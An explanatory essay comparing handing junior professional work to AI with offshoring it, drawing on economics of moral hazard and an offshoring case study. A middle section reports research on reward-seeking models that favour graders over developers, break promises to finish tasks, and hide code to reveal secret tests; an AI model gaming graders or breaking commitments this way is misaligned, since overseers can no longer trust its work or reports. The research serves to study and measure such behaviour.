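# Handing Junior Work to AI and Sending It Offshore: Quality, Accountability and the Training of Experts

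## What junior work is, and how it comes to be offshored or automated

Junior work is the routine part of a profession that beginners have usually done, such as testing cash balances in an audit or fixing small bugs in a program. For thirty years firms in rich countries have sent some of it to cheaper workers abroad, and they now give much of it to artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that the two practices are alike because both hand the work to someone or something that does not care how it turns out. Judging that argument requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what a firm gets from junior work.

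### The output and the trained person

An audit is an independent check of a company's accounts, and a first-year auditor's week is a good example of junior work. First-years spend part of it in walkthroughs, meetings where auditors learn how a client's process runs and what guards against errors in it. At EY, one of the largest accounting firms, first-years support these meetings and take notes while second-years lead them, according to the firm's *What does a typical day or week look like for an apprentice*. They spend much of the rest of the week testing, which means checking what the client has reported against other evidence, for instance by finding its transactions in bank statements.

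Firsthand's careers article *A Day in the Life* follows a staff auditor through a workday. The auditor checks each quantity in a report of a client's holdings against the broker's statement, then "foots" the report, adding up the lines to check the printed total. The total on the cash statement then differs from the bank's by $3 million. The auditor calls the senior auditor, who explains that a month-end deposit is not on the bank statement yet. In the evening the auditor emails the finished work to the senior for review and sign-off.

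The firm gets two products from that day. One is a file showing that the client's figures agree with outside records. Producing it is dull, but Journal of Accountancy's *Tips for first year auditors* calls routine work of this kind critical to the integrity of the audit. The other product is a slightly better-trained auditor, who now knows what a deposit in transit looks like and in a few years may be the senior who takes the call. Nobody planned that lesson, which came with the discrepancy. Beginners have in effect accepted low pay for dull work in exchange for such lessons.

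Other professions work in much the same way. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses résumé data from LinkedIn profiles to show that young workers move into better-paid, less routine occupations within their first decade of work. A job as a financial analyst or programmer may teach what a manager in finance or software needs to know. A firm that hands junior work over can therefore get the same output back and still lose the training that the work provided.

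### Ways of handing work over

Outsourcing means buying work from another firm, in any country. Offshoring means having work done in another country, by another firm or by one's own subsidiary. The economist Alan Blinder noted in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007) that people often confuse the terms, and that much outsourcing stays within the country. A New York bank outsources when it hires a payroll company in Ohio, offshores when it opens its own office in Bangalore, and does both when it hires a software company in India.

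A shared service centre is a firm-affiliated unit that does standard tasks for many of the firm's teams. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), described the big audit firms' centres in December 2024. They may be inside or outside the United States, and may or may not be subsidiaries of a US firm. Their staff work remotely for the team that runs the audit, usually in associate roles. A typical task is footing, which means checking the arithmetic of a schedule the client has prepared. Firsthand's auditor did this by hand.

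AI can automate a task, so that a person at most checks the result, or assist a person who does the task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls assistance "augmentation" and includes in it conversations in which a user learns, gets feedback or works through a task in several rounds. Anthropic (2026) found that 52% of conversations on its chat site in November 2025 were augmentation and 45% automation. Automation dominates the traffic from businesses that connect the model to their own software. These figures cover only one company's customers, and a conversation is a poor unit for measuring a profession's work, but they show that both uses are common. The difference matters for training because a beginner still does the task when AI assists, but not when the firm has automated it.

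### Why offshoring and AI pick out the same tasks

Footing a report is easy to hand to a stranger. The instruction takes one line, the documents travel as files, and anyone can check the answer by adding the column again. Work that a client can write down, send as data and check afterwards suits a worker in another country or an AI model, since both have little but the instructions and the files to go on. The $3 million gap is harder to hand over. Finding it takes only arithmetic, but explaining it took someone who knew of a deposit that the bank statement did not show. That is an example of client-specific knowledge, which is what one must know about a particular client's systems, rules and aims to do that client's work well.

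Blinder used a looser test, asking whether a job ties the worker to a particular place in the United States and whether the service loses quality when delivered electronically. Data entry and programming count as offshorable under this test, unlike child care and taxi driving. How easily a job could move was almost unrelated to how much education its holders had (a rank correlation of +0.08).

Blinder distinguished his test of which work can go abroad from an older idea of David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, that computers take over tasks that follow explicit rules. The two overlap, because routine tasks are also easier to send abroad. But statistical analysis and manuscript editing require judgment, and in 2007 a firm could send them to India but could not give them to a computer. Language models have closed much of that gap because they work from instructions in ordinary language,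 so nobody has to spell out every rule. In *Is AI the new China Shock?*, Franz (2026), an economist at the investment firm Capital Group, puts every task that involves pattern recognition, language processing or data synthesis within AI's reach. Those tasks include a large part of the work Blinder thought could go abroad.

### Blinder's estimates and what became of them

In 2006 Blinder guessed that 42 to 56 million US jobs, some 30 to 40% of the total, could be offshored. For a 2007 paper, he and a research assistant used a database of job descriptions to score the offshorability of 817 occupations from 0 to 100. Programmers and data entry keyers scored 100, bookkeeping clerks 84 and accountants 72. Depending on the cutoff, 22.2%, 25.6% or 29.0% of the jobs of 2004 (28.9, 33.4 or 37.8 million) were or would become "potentially offshorable" within a decade or two. *Alternative Measures of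 Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) also found a share of roughly 25%, using a household survey.

Blinder admitted that the scores were matters of judgment. He hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently, and the two agreed on whether the work could move offshore at all for 587 of 799 occupations. He also repeated that he was counting jobs that could move, and that only a fraction of them would. His one remark about actual employment was that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected.

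Twelve years later, in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, a report for the online freelance marketplace Upwork, Adam Ozimek (2019) matched Blinder's scores to census data on job growth for 414 occupations. He found that the jobs that looked easiest to send abroad in 2007 had grown no faster or slower than the rest. The share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations with the highest scores, so the technology had made it easier to work away from the office, much as Blinder expected. US firms had used it largely to employ people in the United States.

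Upwork sells remote work, so the finding suited it. The result is still hard to dismiss as an account of job totals, but totals leave out pay and can hide losses offset by gains. Jobs that could move abroad may pay less even if they never do, because the availability of workers abroad holds wages down, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Characteristics of offshorable jobs*. Blinder had already estimated that workers in the most offshorable jobs earned about 14% less than their education would predict. Offshoring can also destroy some jobs in an occupation while the cheaper production creates others, a possibility that IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs* treats as an open empirical question.

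Counting offshorable jobs by occupation can miss junior tasks that move abroad while the occupation itself stays. Blinder put auditors among the workers whose jobs were virtually impossible to offshore, but by 2024 one auditor was telling PCAOB staff that cash testing now happened offshore.

The safest lesson for AI forecasts is that a score for what technology could do is a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost. Most AI forecasts start from such a score. *AI versus the China Shock*, a June 2026 analysis that Ozimek co-wrote for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, uses the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up by at least half. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows what share would put the job itself at risk.

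AI may cause more disruption than offshoring did. Offshoring was limited by the supply of skilled workers. Blinder mentioned reports that India's big software firms were already short of skilled staff and that their wages were rising. A firm that wants more AI needs computing capacity, which is also scarce, but it does not have to recruit and train anyone abroad. A check like Ozimek's would also miss a loss that fell only on beginners, and early evidence on AI points to such a loss. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

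### What AI does in professional work in late 2026

AI agents are programs that take a goal, work through the steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, and return a finished result. They are most advanced in software, where by late 2026 they often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024 in the share of problems AI solved on SWE-Bench, a standard coding test. "SWE-bench Verified" (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI declared the main version of the test no longer useful in February 2026. Outside software, the best recent evidence concerns AI that assists people with their work. *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms, two-thirds of whom got a drafting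 assistant built by Google. Google ran and paid for the study. After 90 days, graders who did not know which lawyers had used the assistant scored their drafts 0.38 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 65th percentiles. When the researchers took the tool away, the experienced lawyers' own judgment had improved on average, but the juniors' had not, even though the tool had improved their drafts.

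### The comparison with the China shock

Economists looking for a precedent for AI mostly turn to manufacturing rather than service offshoring. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used the term "China shock" for the damage that fast-growing Chinese imports did to American factory towns, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In the places hit hardest, many displaced workers did not move or change occupations, though economists had expected them to, and wages and labour force participation stayed low for at least a decade.

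Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is following the same course and finds this encouraging. In Apollo's *Is AI the new China shock* (2026), he points out that national unemployment stayed low after 2001 because services, exports and new businesses made up for the lost factory jobs, and he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Franz compares the scale of investment, estimating that spending on AI hardware alone will reach $10 to 15 trillion worldwide over the next decade, against about $20 trillion of Chinese fixed investment between 2000 and 2010. He also argues that AI will lower the price of cognitive work as Chinese factories lowered the price of goods.

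Autor himself rejects the comparison between AI and Chinese imports. In an interview quoted in Rogelberg's *‘The gains will be substantial’* (2026), he said American firms experienced Chinese imports as "a pure negative competitive shock", a rival who charged much less, whereas many firms will experience AI as a gain in productivity. He also expects AI to affect particular functions across the economy rather than single industries or regions. But he told Lichtenberg he worries that AI will remove some specialties while creating others, and that most people who lose the old careers will not get the new ones.

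The Economic Innovation Group bases its objection on which workers are exposed. It compared the 5% of American workers who faced the steepest rise in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007, about six million people, with the workers whose tasks AI can do. Most of the factory workers had no education beyond high school, whereas most of the workers exposed to AI have at least a bachelor's degree, and they earn more. They are also spread more evenly across the country. The ten local labour markets most exposed to Chinese competition had 5.8 times the average exposure, compared with 1.2 times for the ten most exposed to AI. The difference in pay matters because the China shock did not hurt all the workers exposed to it. Over 16 years, the lowest-paid third lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing.

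The paper also includes arguments against its own position. AI could arrive much faster than Chinese imports did, and on the paper's widest definition it affects 27% of workers. The paper describes a sudden collapse as unlikely, partly because data centres take years to build.

The argument is weaker for beginners. Educated workers fared well in the China shock because they had skills they could take elsewhere. A graduate in the first year of an audit job has a degree but was going to learn much of the skill on the job.

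## The argument that AI resembles a contractor who does not care

Whether AI takes over beginners' work depends partly on how well it does that work. People who have managed outsourced projects often doubt that it does the work well, and some compare AI to a contractor who loses nothing if the job goes badly. The comparison draws on a well-developed economic theory of why hired workers cut corners. That theory explains some of AI's failures, but it assumes motives that a model does not have.

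### The argument in its authors' versions

In *AI is Like Outsourcing*, Brent Ozar, a consultant on Microsoft's SQL Server database, contrasts a trusted employee with a stranger hired from a freelance site. The employee does good work but is expensive and has limited hours. The stranger is cheap and nearly always available, but the quality of the work varies. The client can reduce the variation by clarifying the task, writing procedures and building automated checks. Ozar calls AI "unknown, outsourced code" and expects firms to buy it anyway, as they bought outsourced call centres, because it is cheap and instantly available. Nico Appel's *Building with AI Is Outsourcing* lists problems that AI shares with outsourcing, including dependency, responsibility for the work, possible theft of intellectual property and the need to manage providers.

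Neither Ozar nor Appel mentions caring. Ozar worries that the client cannot tell in advance what it will get, and a stranger may care a great deal. Other versions of the argument do address motive. Vipul Bhardwaj, writing on the professional network Peerlist, argues that delegation used to require "skin in the game", meaning risk, reputation and consequences, and that AI agents work without any of these.

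Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor who mostly favours delegating to AI, gives the most careful version of this argument in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026). Employees acquire judgment and knowledge of the organisation as their employers train them and trust them with more. Spinellis writes that an AI agent does not normally keep dependable memories of past work or "become committed to the organization's success". A conscientious employee may also object to an instruction, or notice that it is formally correct but makes no sense, which an agent often will not do. Spinellis would therefore give agents bounded, reversible work that someone can check.

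*The AI Delegation Paradox* (2026) argues that clients who offshored software work in the 2000s and 2010s lost the ability to judge it because they had stopped doing it themselves. They received code that looked complete and found months later that nobody on their own staff understood it well enough to maintain it. On this account, the main problem was the clients' loss of ability rather than the offshore programmers.

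Together these versions give an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A worker with no stake in the result does well only the parts that someone checks.
2. Professional work is costly to check, because judging it takes much of the skill that doing it takes.
3. An AI model has no stake in the result.
4. AI work is therefore poor unless someone oversees it closely, and the oversight cost eats up the saving.

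### Why a hired worker does what someone checks

The premise about workers is a case of moral hazard, in which people put in less effort or care when someone else bears the consequences of a bad result. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), it arises when effort is a burden to the worker and the client cannot fully see it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defines it more plainly as the worker not working as hard on the client's project as on their own.

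*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out a simple model of this problem. The worker chooses an effort e. The client sees only the result x = e + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error, and pays β + αx, a fixed wage plus a share α of the result. The worker adds effort until the burden of a little more equals the extra pay it brings, so a larger share leads to more effort. A larger share also makes pay depend more on luck, and the client has to compensate a worker who dislikes that risk. The best share is α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. The share should therefore be smaller when the result is a noisier measure of effort.

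But most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewarding the part the client can measure draws effort away from the rest. In their leading example, a school that pays teachers by test scores gets less teaching of curiosity and creative thinking.

In an invented example, a law firm hires a reviewer to read contracts for eight hours. A careful reading takes 15 minutes and is worth $20 to the firm, because it finds most of the problems. A skim takes five minutes and is worth $4. The firm can count the contracts but cannot see how carefully the reviewer read them.

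| Pay and way of working | Contracts read | Value to firm | Reviewer's pay | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 a day, careful | 32 | $640 | $240 | $400 |
| $240 a day, skimming | 96 | $384 | $240 | $144 |
| $5 a contract, careful | 32 | $640 | $160 | $480 |
| $5 a contract, skimming | 96 | $384 | $480 | −$96 |

On a day rate, the reviewer earns the same for skimming as for careful reading, and so has no reason to refuse when the firm asks for care. At $5 a contract, skimming pays three times as much as careful reading, so the reviewer skims and the firm loses money. A higher rate per contract would only increase the loss. The day rate depends on people being willing to work up to some limit without extra pay, an assumption that Holmstrom and Milgrom make explicit. A reviewer who would rather read nothing at all has to be paid by some kind of count, which again rewards skimming.

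They used the same reasoning to explain why commercial building contracts often include a bonus for finishing on time, while home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are miserable for the homeowner. A commercial buyer can specify and check quality, but a homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a deadline bonus would draw the builder's effort away from both.

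The example also shows how oversight can use up a saving. Suppose an employee would do the careful reading for $400 a day, so that the $240 contractor saves $160. If a senior lawyer's time costs $120 an hour and rechecking a contract takes five minutes, each check costs $10, and the saving is gone after 16 checks, half of a careful day's work. But if an AI model could read the 32 contracts for $5, it would save $395, and the senior could check every contract for $320 and still leave a saving of $75. With a worker this cheap, the argument's conclusion about cost holds only if checking costs nearly as much as having the employee do the work, as it may if five minutes is too short to find the errors.

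Having a stake does not guarantee care either. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers daily on sales to existing customers and paid them accordingly. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Spinellis's example is Nick Leeson, the trader whose concealed losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. A trader with nothing to lose from admitting the losses would have had less reason to hide them.

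### Three things "caring" can mean

In the argument, "caring" means having a stake in the result through pay, reputation or liability. The word can also mean wanting the client to do well, whether or not the worker benefits. People also say that a worker does not care when the worker only lacks knowledge about the client, such as which customers the client must avoid annoying.

Pay and penalties are largely substitutes for shared aims. A penalty clause gives a contractor a stake in work whose aims he does not share, while a volunteer who shares the aims works without pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that no incentive pay is needed when worker and client have the same objective. Knowledge is a separate matter. Their model assumes that the worker already knows what the tasks are and can follow an instruction about how to divide the time, so it does not cover a worker who misunderstands the job.

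Two imagined contractors show why the difference matters. Both take over cash testing from Firsthand's auditor and find the same $3 million gap between the client's books and the bank statement.

One contractor is indifferent but knows everything about the client. She knows that a month-end deposit usually explains a gap between the books and the bank statement, so she writes "deposit in transit" and stops for the day without checking the next statement to see whether the money arrived. She is right nearly every month, but her file looks the same in the month when somebody has stolen the money. A reviewer who asks for the later statement would improve her work, and the prospect of losing the contract might too, but explaining the client's business to her would not.

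The other is devoted but ignorant. He would never sign off on a gap he could not explain, but he has never heard of a deposit in transit, so he stays late adding up the columns again and finally reports a theft. A penalty clause would only make him more anxious. One sentence from the senior auditor would solve the problem, and next month he would get it right. He is more dangerous when he does not realise how little he knows and "corrects" the books.

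Both contractors need oversight, but the client has to spot-check the indifferent one indefinitely, while the devoted one mostly needs explanations, and fewer each month if he remembers what he learns. A client that blames every bad file on indifference will pay for inspections when it should have written better instructions. Clients may often make this mistake with outsourcing too, since researchers found offshore staff to be motivated.

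Gwern Branwen makes a similar diagnosis of AI in the essay *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*. To identify tasks that AI handles badly, Branwen asks whether one could hand the task to a person who worked for free. Often the answer is no, because explaining the task takes longer than doing it. Branwen had spent an hour or two on a short essay about why cats bite during petting, and feedback from 2024 chatbots added less than 5% of its value. Branwen thought the same models could probably have written the piece if they had had access to the notes, earlier essays and formatting rules behind it. In this they resembled the devoted but ignorant contractor. The test does not detect indifference, however, since a person working for free may also be indifferent.

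Some philosophers mean something deeper by caring. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces the line "computers don't give a damn" to a 1979 essay by John Haugeland. Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea into a distinction between reckoning, which computers do, and judgment. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* describes this judgment as including ethical commitment and responsible action. Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* adds that a system with judgment must be vulnerable to real threats.

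If that is right, the argument about contractors is strongest for tasks that need judgment, such as deciding whether a client's odd explanation is believable. It is weak for adding up the columns in a report, which a calculator does reliably without caring. Most junior work falls in between. Even for the harder tasks, a lack of commitment is a reason to expect errors, but the client still has to find out how many there are.

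### What a model has instead of a motive

A model has no salary or career. As Kropp of the consulting firm BCG told Fortune (2026), AI "can't be hired or fired". The premise that it has no stake therefore looks safe, but the premise about workers is harder to apply to a model. The reviewer in the example skims because careful reading takes time that could be spent earning more money. A model has no other paid work to save time for and does not get bored, so it does not shirk the way a worker does.

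*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the theory of agency costs to AI. These costs are what a client loses by delegating to someone with different interests or information. The theory divides them into the cost of monitoring, the cost of constraints that bind the worker, and the losses that remain after both. A worker's choices usually differ from the client's because their interests differ. An artificial agent has no interests of its own, but its choices still differ from the client's. Incentive pay, the usual remedy, has no effect on it, which leaves human review and limits on what the agent can do.

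Part of the difference comes from the client. *Teaming Up with AI* points out that it is hard to communicate one's goals fully, and a model working from incomplete instructions is again like the devoted but ignorant contractor. The rest comes from training, which can make AI resemble the indifferent contractor.

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model on tasks such as coding. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, often by running tests on the code, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to this process. The score plays the role of the $5 per contract, and training pushes the model towards what the grader measures. This can produce a model that does what its developers intended, or a reward-seeking model, which does what it expects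 the grader to score well. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found a way to test whether a model sides with its grader or its developer when the two want different things (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They began with coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and style guides, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotes and the company's leadership wanted double quotes. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed, then gave both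 copies coding tasks. If the first copy used single quotes much more often than the second, the model was siding with the grader.

The two parties had to disagree for the test to work. In preliminary trials, the documents described one party's preference at a time, and models inferred that the others shared it, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such statements or recognise a test.

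They applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, copies saved at different stages of training. They trained 36 versions of each, covering three questions of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up European law. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early ones did. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on a set of longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent. These longer exercises look more like delegated professional work.

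Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then cannot finish its coding task without it. After reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any documents. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rate was 9%. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

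The method also passed a check on models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward. On one of the style questions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had trained in the same way, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

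These results do not show how often commercial AI products cheat. The o3 checkpoints came from the middle of a training run without safety training, and the researchers planted the preferences themselves and measured mostly coding. But they also cite a finding about a public model. The testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and recorded more cheating by it than by any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. The team expects reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the summary on OpenAI's alignment blog.

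A reward-seeking model would behave as the argument says workers do, but not for a worker's reasons. It would do well on whatever someone checks, and where a check was weak, it would produce work that looked correct but might not be. The researchers' definition leaves open whether such a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. If it were protecting another goal, it would have something close to a stake.

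A model differs from an indifferent contractor in whose checks shape its behaviour. The contractor learns what the client inspects, so the client can change the contractor's behaviour by inspecting something else or threatening to end the contract. Much of a model's behaviour comes from graders that its developer used before the client saw it. The client can still catch bad work, but improving the model's goals is mostly up to the developer.

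### The AI company's stake

In ordinary outsourcing, the worker's own stake is only part of what protects the client. Workers on fixed pay also work hard to impress future employers, a motive economists call career concerns. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that Holmström showed this motive removes moral hazard completely only under special conditions. The vendor has a contract and a reputation to protect, and can replace staff who do poor work. An AI company also has a reputation, so perhaps its stake can protect the client where the model's cannot.

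The company, however, poses a moral hazard of its own. Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Because the price is fixed in advance, the company earns more if it secretly uses a cheaper, worse model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that buys summaries of medical notes and cannot easily recognise a poor one. Research cited in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that a substitution is hard to detect from the responses alone. Customers must also trust the company's token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) describes a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, which the company could report as four. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) raises similar concerns about agents that choose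 their own tools and charge for the computing they use. These papers show that a company would gain by cheating, but not that any company has done so.

Economists' standard answer is to pay for results, but this is difficult with AI services. Suppose a company can send each of a client's tasks to an expensive model or a cheap one. If the number of tasks is fixed, the client can get the company to use the expensive model at the lowest expected cost by paying a large sum only if every task succeeds. But most AI services have no fixed end, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) shows that if the client leaves after the first failure, the company never collects the sum and so has no reason to pay for the better model.

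Reputation fills some of the gap. Millions of people use the same few models and outside organisations test them, so a general fall in quality would soon become known. An offshoring vendor with a dozen clients faces no such public scrutiny, but losing one would hurt it far more than losing one audit firm would hurt a large AI company. Reputation also depends on the faults that customers notice, which makes it, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, another reward for the visible part of the work. A summary that reads well but omits a drug allergy does not damage the company's name until somebody finds the omission.

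The person in the client firm who uses the AI still has a job and a reputation to lose, however the law assigns liability, but may also stop caring. Kropp complained in Fortune that employees became lazier when their firms presented AI tools as colleagues, because they felt they could pass the responsibility on to the software. Moral hazard theory predicts something similar. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a worker with an AI assistant can always submit its answer unchanged, and under some payment schemes the cost of keeping that worker attentive rises steeply as the AI improves.

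For example, suppose that checking an answer takes effort that a worker values at $2 and always catches an error, and that the firm pays a bonus for each correct answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the bonus must be at least $200.

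## What offshoring did to quality and oversight costs

Sending software work to India often failed to pay off, even though programmers there earned so much less than those in Europe and the United States that the savings should have made up for some failures. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, quoted an executive at GE Real Estate who thought that someone earning $10,000 a year in Hyderabad could cost an American company four to eight times that amount. Part of the gap is the vendor's overheads and profit, and part is oversight cost, the time and money the client spends specifying, explaining, checking and correcting the work. The vendors' staff may have needed that oversight because they were indifferent or because they lacked client-specific knowledge.

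### Six software projects sent to India

*Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) compared six projects that one large German financial firm had bought from Indian vendors. Three built or rebuilt software and three maintained it. With two of the firm's managers, the researchers chose projects of similar size and starting date, including at least two that had gone well financially and at least two that had gone badly. They then held 27 interviews, most about two hours long, with project managers, team members, business staff and the vendors' staff.

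They sorted what the client spent beyond its payments to the vendor into four kinds of cost:

- Specification and design means working out what the software must do and sometimes how to build it. The manager of a billing project said the requirements had to be so precise that the client ended up doing most of the work.
- Knowledge transfer means teaching the vendor's staff about the client's business and systems. On one maintenance project, German staff complained of repeating something a hundred times.
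- Control means checking the work and how the vendor does it. On one project the client built its own technical version in order to judge whether the vendor's was right.
- Coordination means dividing up the work and connecting the people. Every new coordinator from the vendor, for example, needed passwords and access to a range of systems.

| Project | Client-specific knowledge needed | Oversight cost | Quality below expectations | Contract |
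|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High | Yes | Fixed price |
| Building a billing system for corporate customers | High | High | Yes | Fixed price |
| Maintaining a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Yes | Fixed price |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high | Yes | Fixed price |
| Maintaining software for customer access | Medium | Low | No | Time and materials |
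| Building a web portal | Low to medium | Low to medium | Yes | Fixed price |

The client was disappointed with the quality in five of the six projects. Oversight costs mostly rose with how much client-specific knowledge the work needed. The current-account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that the business unit no longer knew. The vendor was supposed to do 60% of the work on it, but the client ended up doing 70%. The manager of the billing project needed three extra people to coordinate the vendor's staff in Germany, at a cost of about €600,000. The web portal was easier to hand over because it only displayed market data, so the vendor's programmers did not have to understand how the rates were calculated.

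### Did the vendors shirk, or did they lack knowledge?

Economists have two explanations for why oversight costs more when the work needs a lot of client-specific knowledge. The first, from Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, is opportunism. What a vendor's programmers learn about one bank's old software is useless for the vendor's other customers, so the vendor is tempted to skimp on the learning or quietly lend the programmers to another account. The client therefore has to monitor the vendor.

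According to the knowledge-based view of the firm, even an honest vendor is costly to oversee because it lacks what the client's staff have learned over decades. The client must either teach the vendor this knowledge or write instructions detailed enough for the vendor to manage without it, then check for remaining misunderstandings.

Both explanations predict high costs in the same projects, so the ratings in the table can't show which is right. Dibbern and colleagues therefore looked at why the client was spending the time. The client's staff mostly described their checks as a search for misunderstandings, rather than the guard against neglect that would be expected if opportunism were the main trouble. They saw the vendors' programmers as highly motivated and willing to learn the firm's systems, even on the two projects that demanded the most learning. The software fell short because the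 programmers did not understand the client's needs or the business behind them. The client had expected the vendor to work out the old current-account program with its own analysis tools, but the vendor's staff depended on the client's help. "Somebody from here would already have this knowledge," one of the client's team members said.

The client did have one complaint, about staffing, that looks like opportunism by the vendors. Many of the programmers had come straight from university, and staff changed often on four of the six projects. The researchers suggest that the vendors should have disclosed their staffing problems before signing the contract. One vendor started a project with experienced people and later replaced them with less experienced local staff. On the payment platform, the client's project manager responded by reading CVs and choosing almost every member of the vendor's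 team.

The programmers were therefore closer to the devoted but ignorant contractor in the earlier example, while their employers sometimes behaved more like the indifferent one. A vendor on a fixed price receives the same sum whoever does the work, so it gains by sending cheaper beginners. On the one project with no quality complaints, the client paid the vendor for time and materials. That fits the theory of moral hazard, but two people on that team had also worked on a related project for the same client, and six projects are too few to separate the effect of the contract from that of experience.

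The interviews are better evidence about the programmers than about the vendors that employ them. Clients cannot see a vendor's opportunism, so they can think well of a vendor that is taking advantage of them. The vendors' interviewees also avoided remarks that might reflect badly on their companies.

The client's staff also said that the Indian programmers rarely admitted to not understanding something and followed specifications without questioning them. Dibbern and colleagues attribute this to a more hierarchical working culture, but they acknowledge that the researchers who selected and analysed the data were German or had studied in Germany. One of the vendors said that culture was never a problem. New graduates in any country may also hesitate to tell an important customer that they are lost. Programmers could work from a wrong specification for a long time before anyone noticed. One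 team spent a long time on a document before the client saw that it had gone in a completely different direction. The client learned to ask for partial results early and to have the programmers explain instructions back.

The study also covers only one firm, one client country and one vendor country. It did not compare the projects with similar work done in-house, so it cannot show whether the firm's own beginners would have needed less help. The client never recorded the hours its staff spent on oversight, so the researchers rated each project's costs as low, medium or high from what people told them, although the project managers later agreed with the ratings. The study measured quality by the client's satisfaction, not by a count of defects.

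### A formula for the cost of delegating

The cost of a delegated task can be written as

cost = wS + (P + wV)/q + expected loss from missed errors

Here w is the cost of an hour of the client's time, S is the hours spent specifying and explaining the task, P is the price of one attempt, V is the hours spent checking each attempt, and q is the chance that an attempt is acceptable. Dividing by q accounts for repeated attempts. If four attempts in five are acceptable, the client pays for and checks 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. The last term is the chance that an error gets past the check, multiplied by the damage it does.

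In an invented example, a task takes an employee ten hours at $100 an hour, so doing it in-house costs $1,000. A vendor abroad charges $200 per attempt. The client spends three hours explaining the task and two hours checking each attempt, and 80% of attempts are acceptable. Leaving missed errors aside, the cost is $300 + ($200 + $200)/0.8 = $800, a saving of $200.

On average, $250 of that $800 goes to the vendor and $550 pays for the client's own time, so the task would still cost $550 if the vendor worked for nothing. The saving disappears if explaining takes five hours instead of three, which raises the total to $1,000, or if explaining still takes three hours but only 57% of attempts are acceptable. Missed errors can also cancel the saving without showing up in anyone's hours. If one in 50 accepted tasks contains an error that later costs $10,000, the expected loss is $200 per task.

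Specification and knowledge transfer costs count toward S, control costs count toward V, and coordination adds to both. Work that needs a lot of client-specific knowledge is expensive to delegate because S is high and q is low.

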